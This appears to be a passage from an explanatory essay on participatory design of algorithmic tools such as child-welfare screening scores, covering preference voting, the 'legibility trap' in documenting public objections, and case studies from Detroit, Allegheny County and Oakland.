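The method is still a form of imitation, but it learns from new choices by several groups instead of the staff's past decisions. This makes it suitable for questions about priorities. It would be much less useful for identifying which children are in danger, because a vote can't correct a mistaken belief that all the voters share. A county could use it to decide how to weigh a needless visit against a missed case of neglect, but would still need data on outcomes to estimate how likely each one was. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same voting method for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not test it.

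### When affected people question the score itself

412 Food Rescue wanted a ranking, and the participants helped decide what it should be. People affected by a tool may instead object to having one. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites earlier studies in which participants challenged a system's premises or described alternatives that agencies had no procedure for considering. Participants in these studies included families in the child-welfare system and unhoused people.

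Pandey and Saxena explain this with what they call the legibility trap. An agency has to document public participation, so it records things such as attendance and comments sorted by theme. These categories have room for a request for a clearer explanation of the score but not for a demand that families not be scored at all, so the demand tends to disappear from the record even when officials mean well.

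They analysed 22 public documents about three systems. In Detroit, public participation in the police surveillance programme was fully documented but changed nothing. In Allegheny County, they argue, decisions about buying and designing the tool had settled the question before the public was involved. Participation had more effect in Oakland, where a local law covers the purchase of surveillance technology, although people who campaigned for the law saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

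Documents can show which objections an agency wrote down, but not what officials heard or why they went ahead. Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases to illustrate different versions of their argument, so the cases can't show how common the trap is. They cite a survey of more than 80 papers, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which found that most projects used participants as sources of information without giving them any power over the decision. The survey also found that the field has no shared principles, so readers can infer little from the word "participatory" alone about how much influence people had.

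Power may matter more than the design method. Pandey and Saxena note that an early Scandinavian project produced a legal agreement backed by trade unions, which could hold an employer to it. Hotline workers who suggest a 90-day target can't make the county adopt it, and the families have even less power. In the most effective change of target described earlier, from health costs to an index that included illness, researchers had the data to show the manufacturer what was wrong.

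Giving affected people more power would raise the question of which people. Hotline workers wanted more control over the score, while a parent might want the right to see and challenge it, or no score at all. A parent who has been through a needless investigation and an adult who grew up in a dangerous home that nobody visited may give opposite advice about when to send an investigator. The children the calls are about can't take part in a workshop, and their interests may differ from those of their parents and of the screeners.
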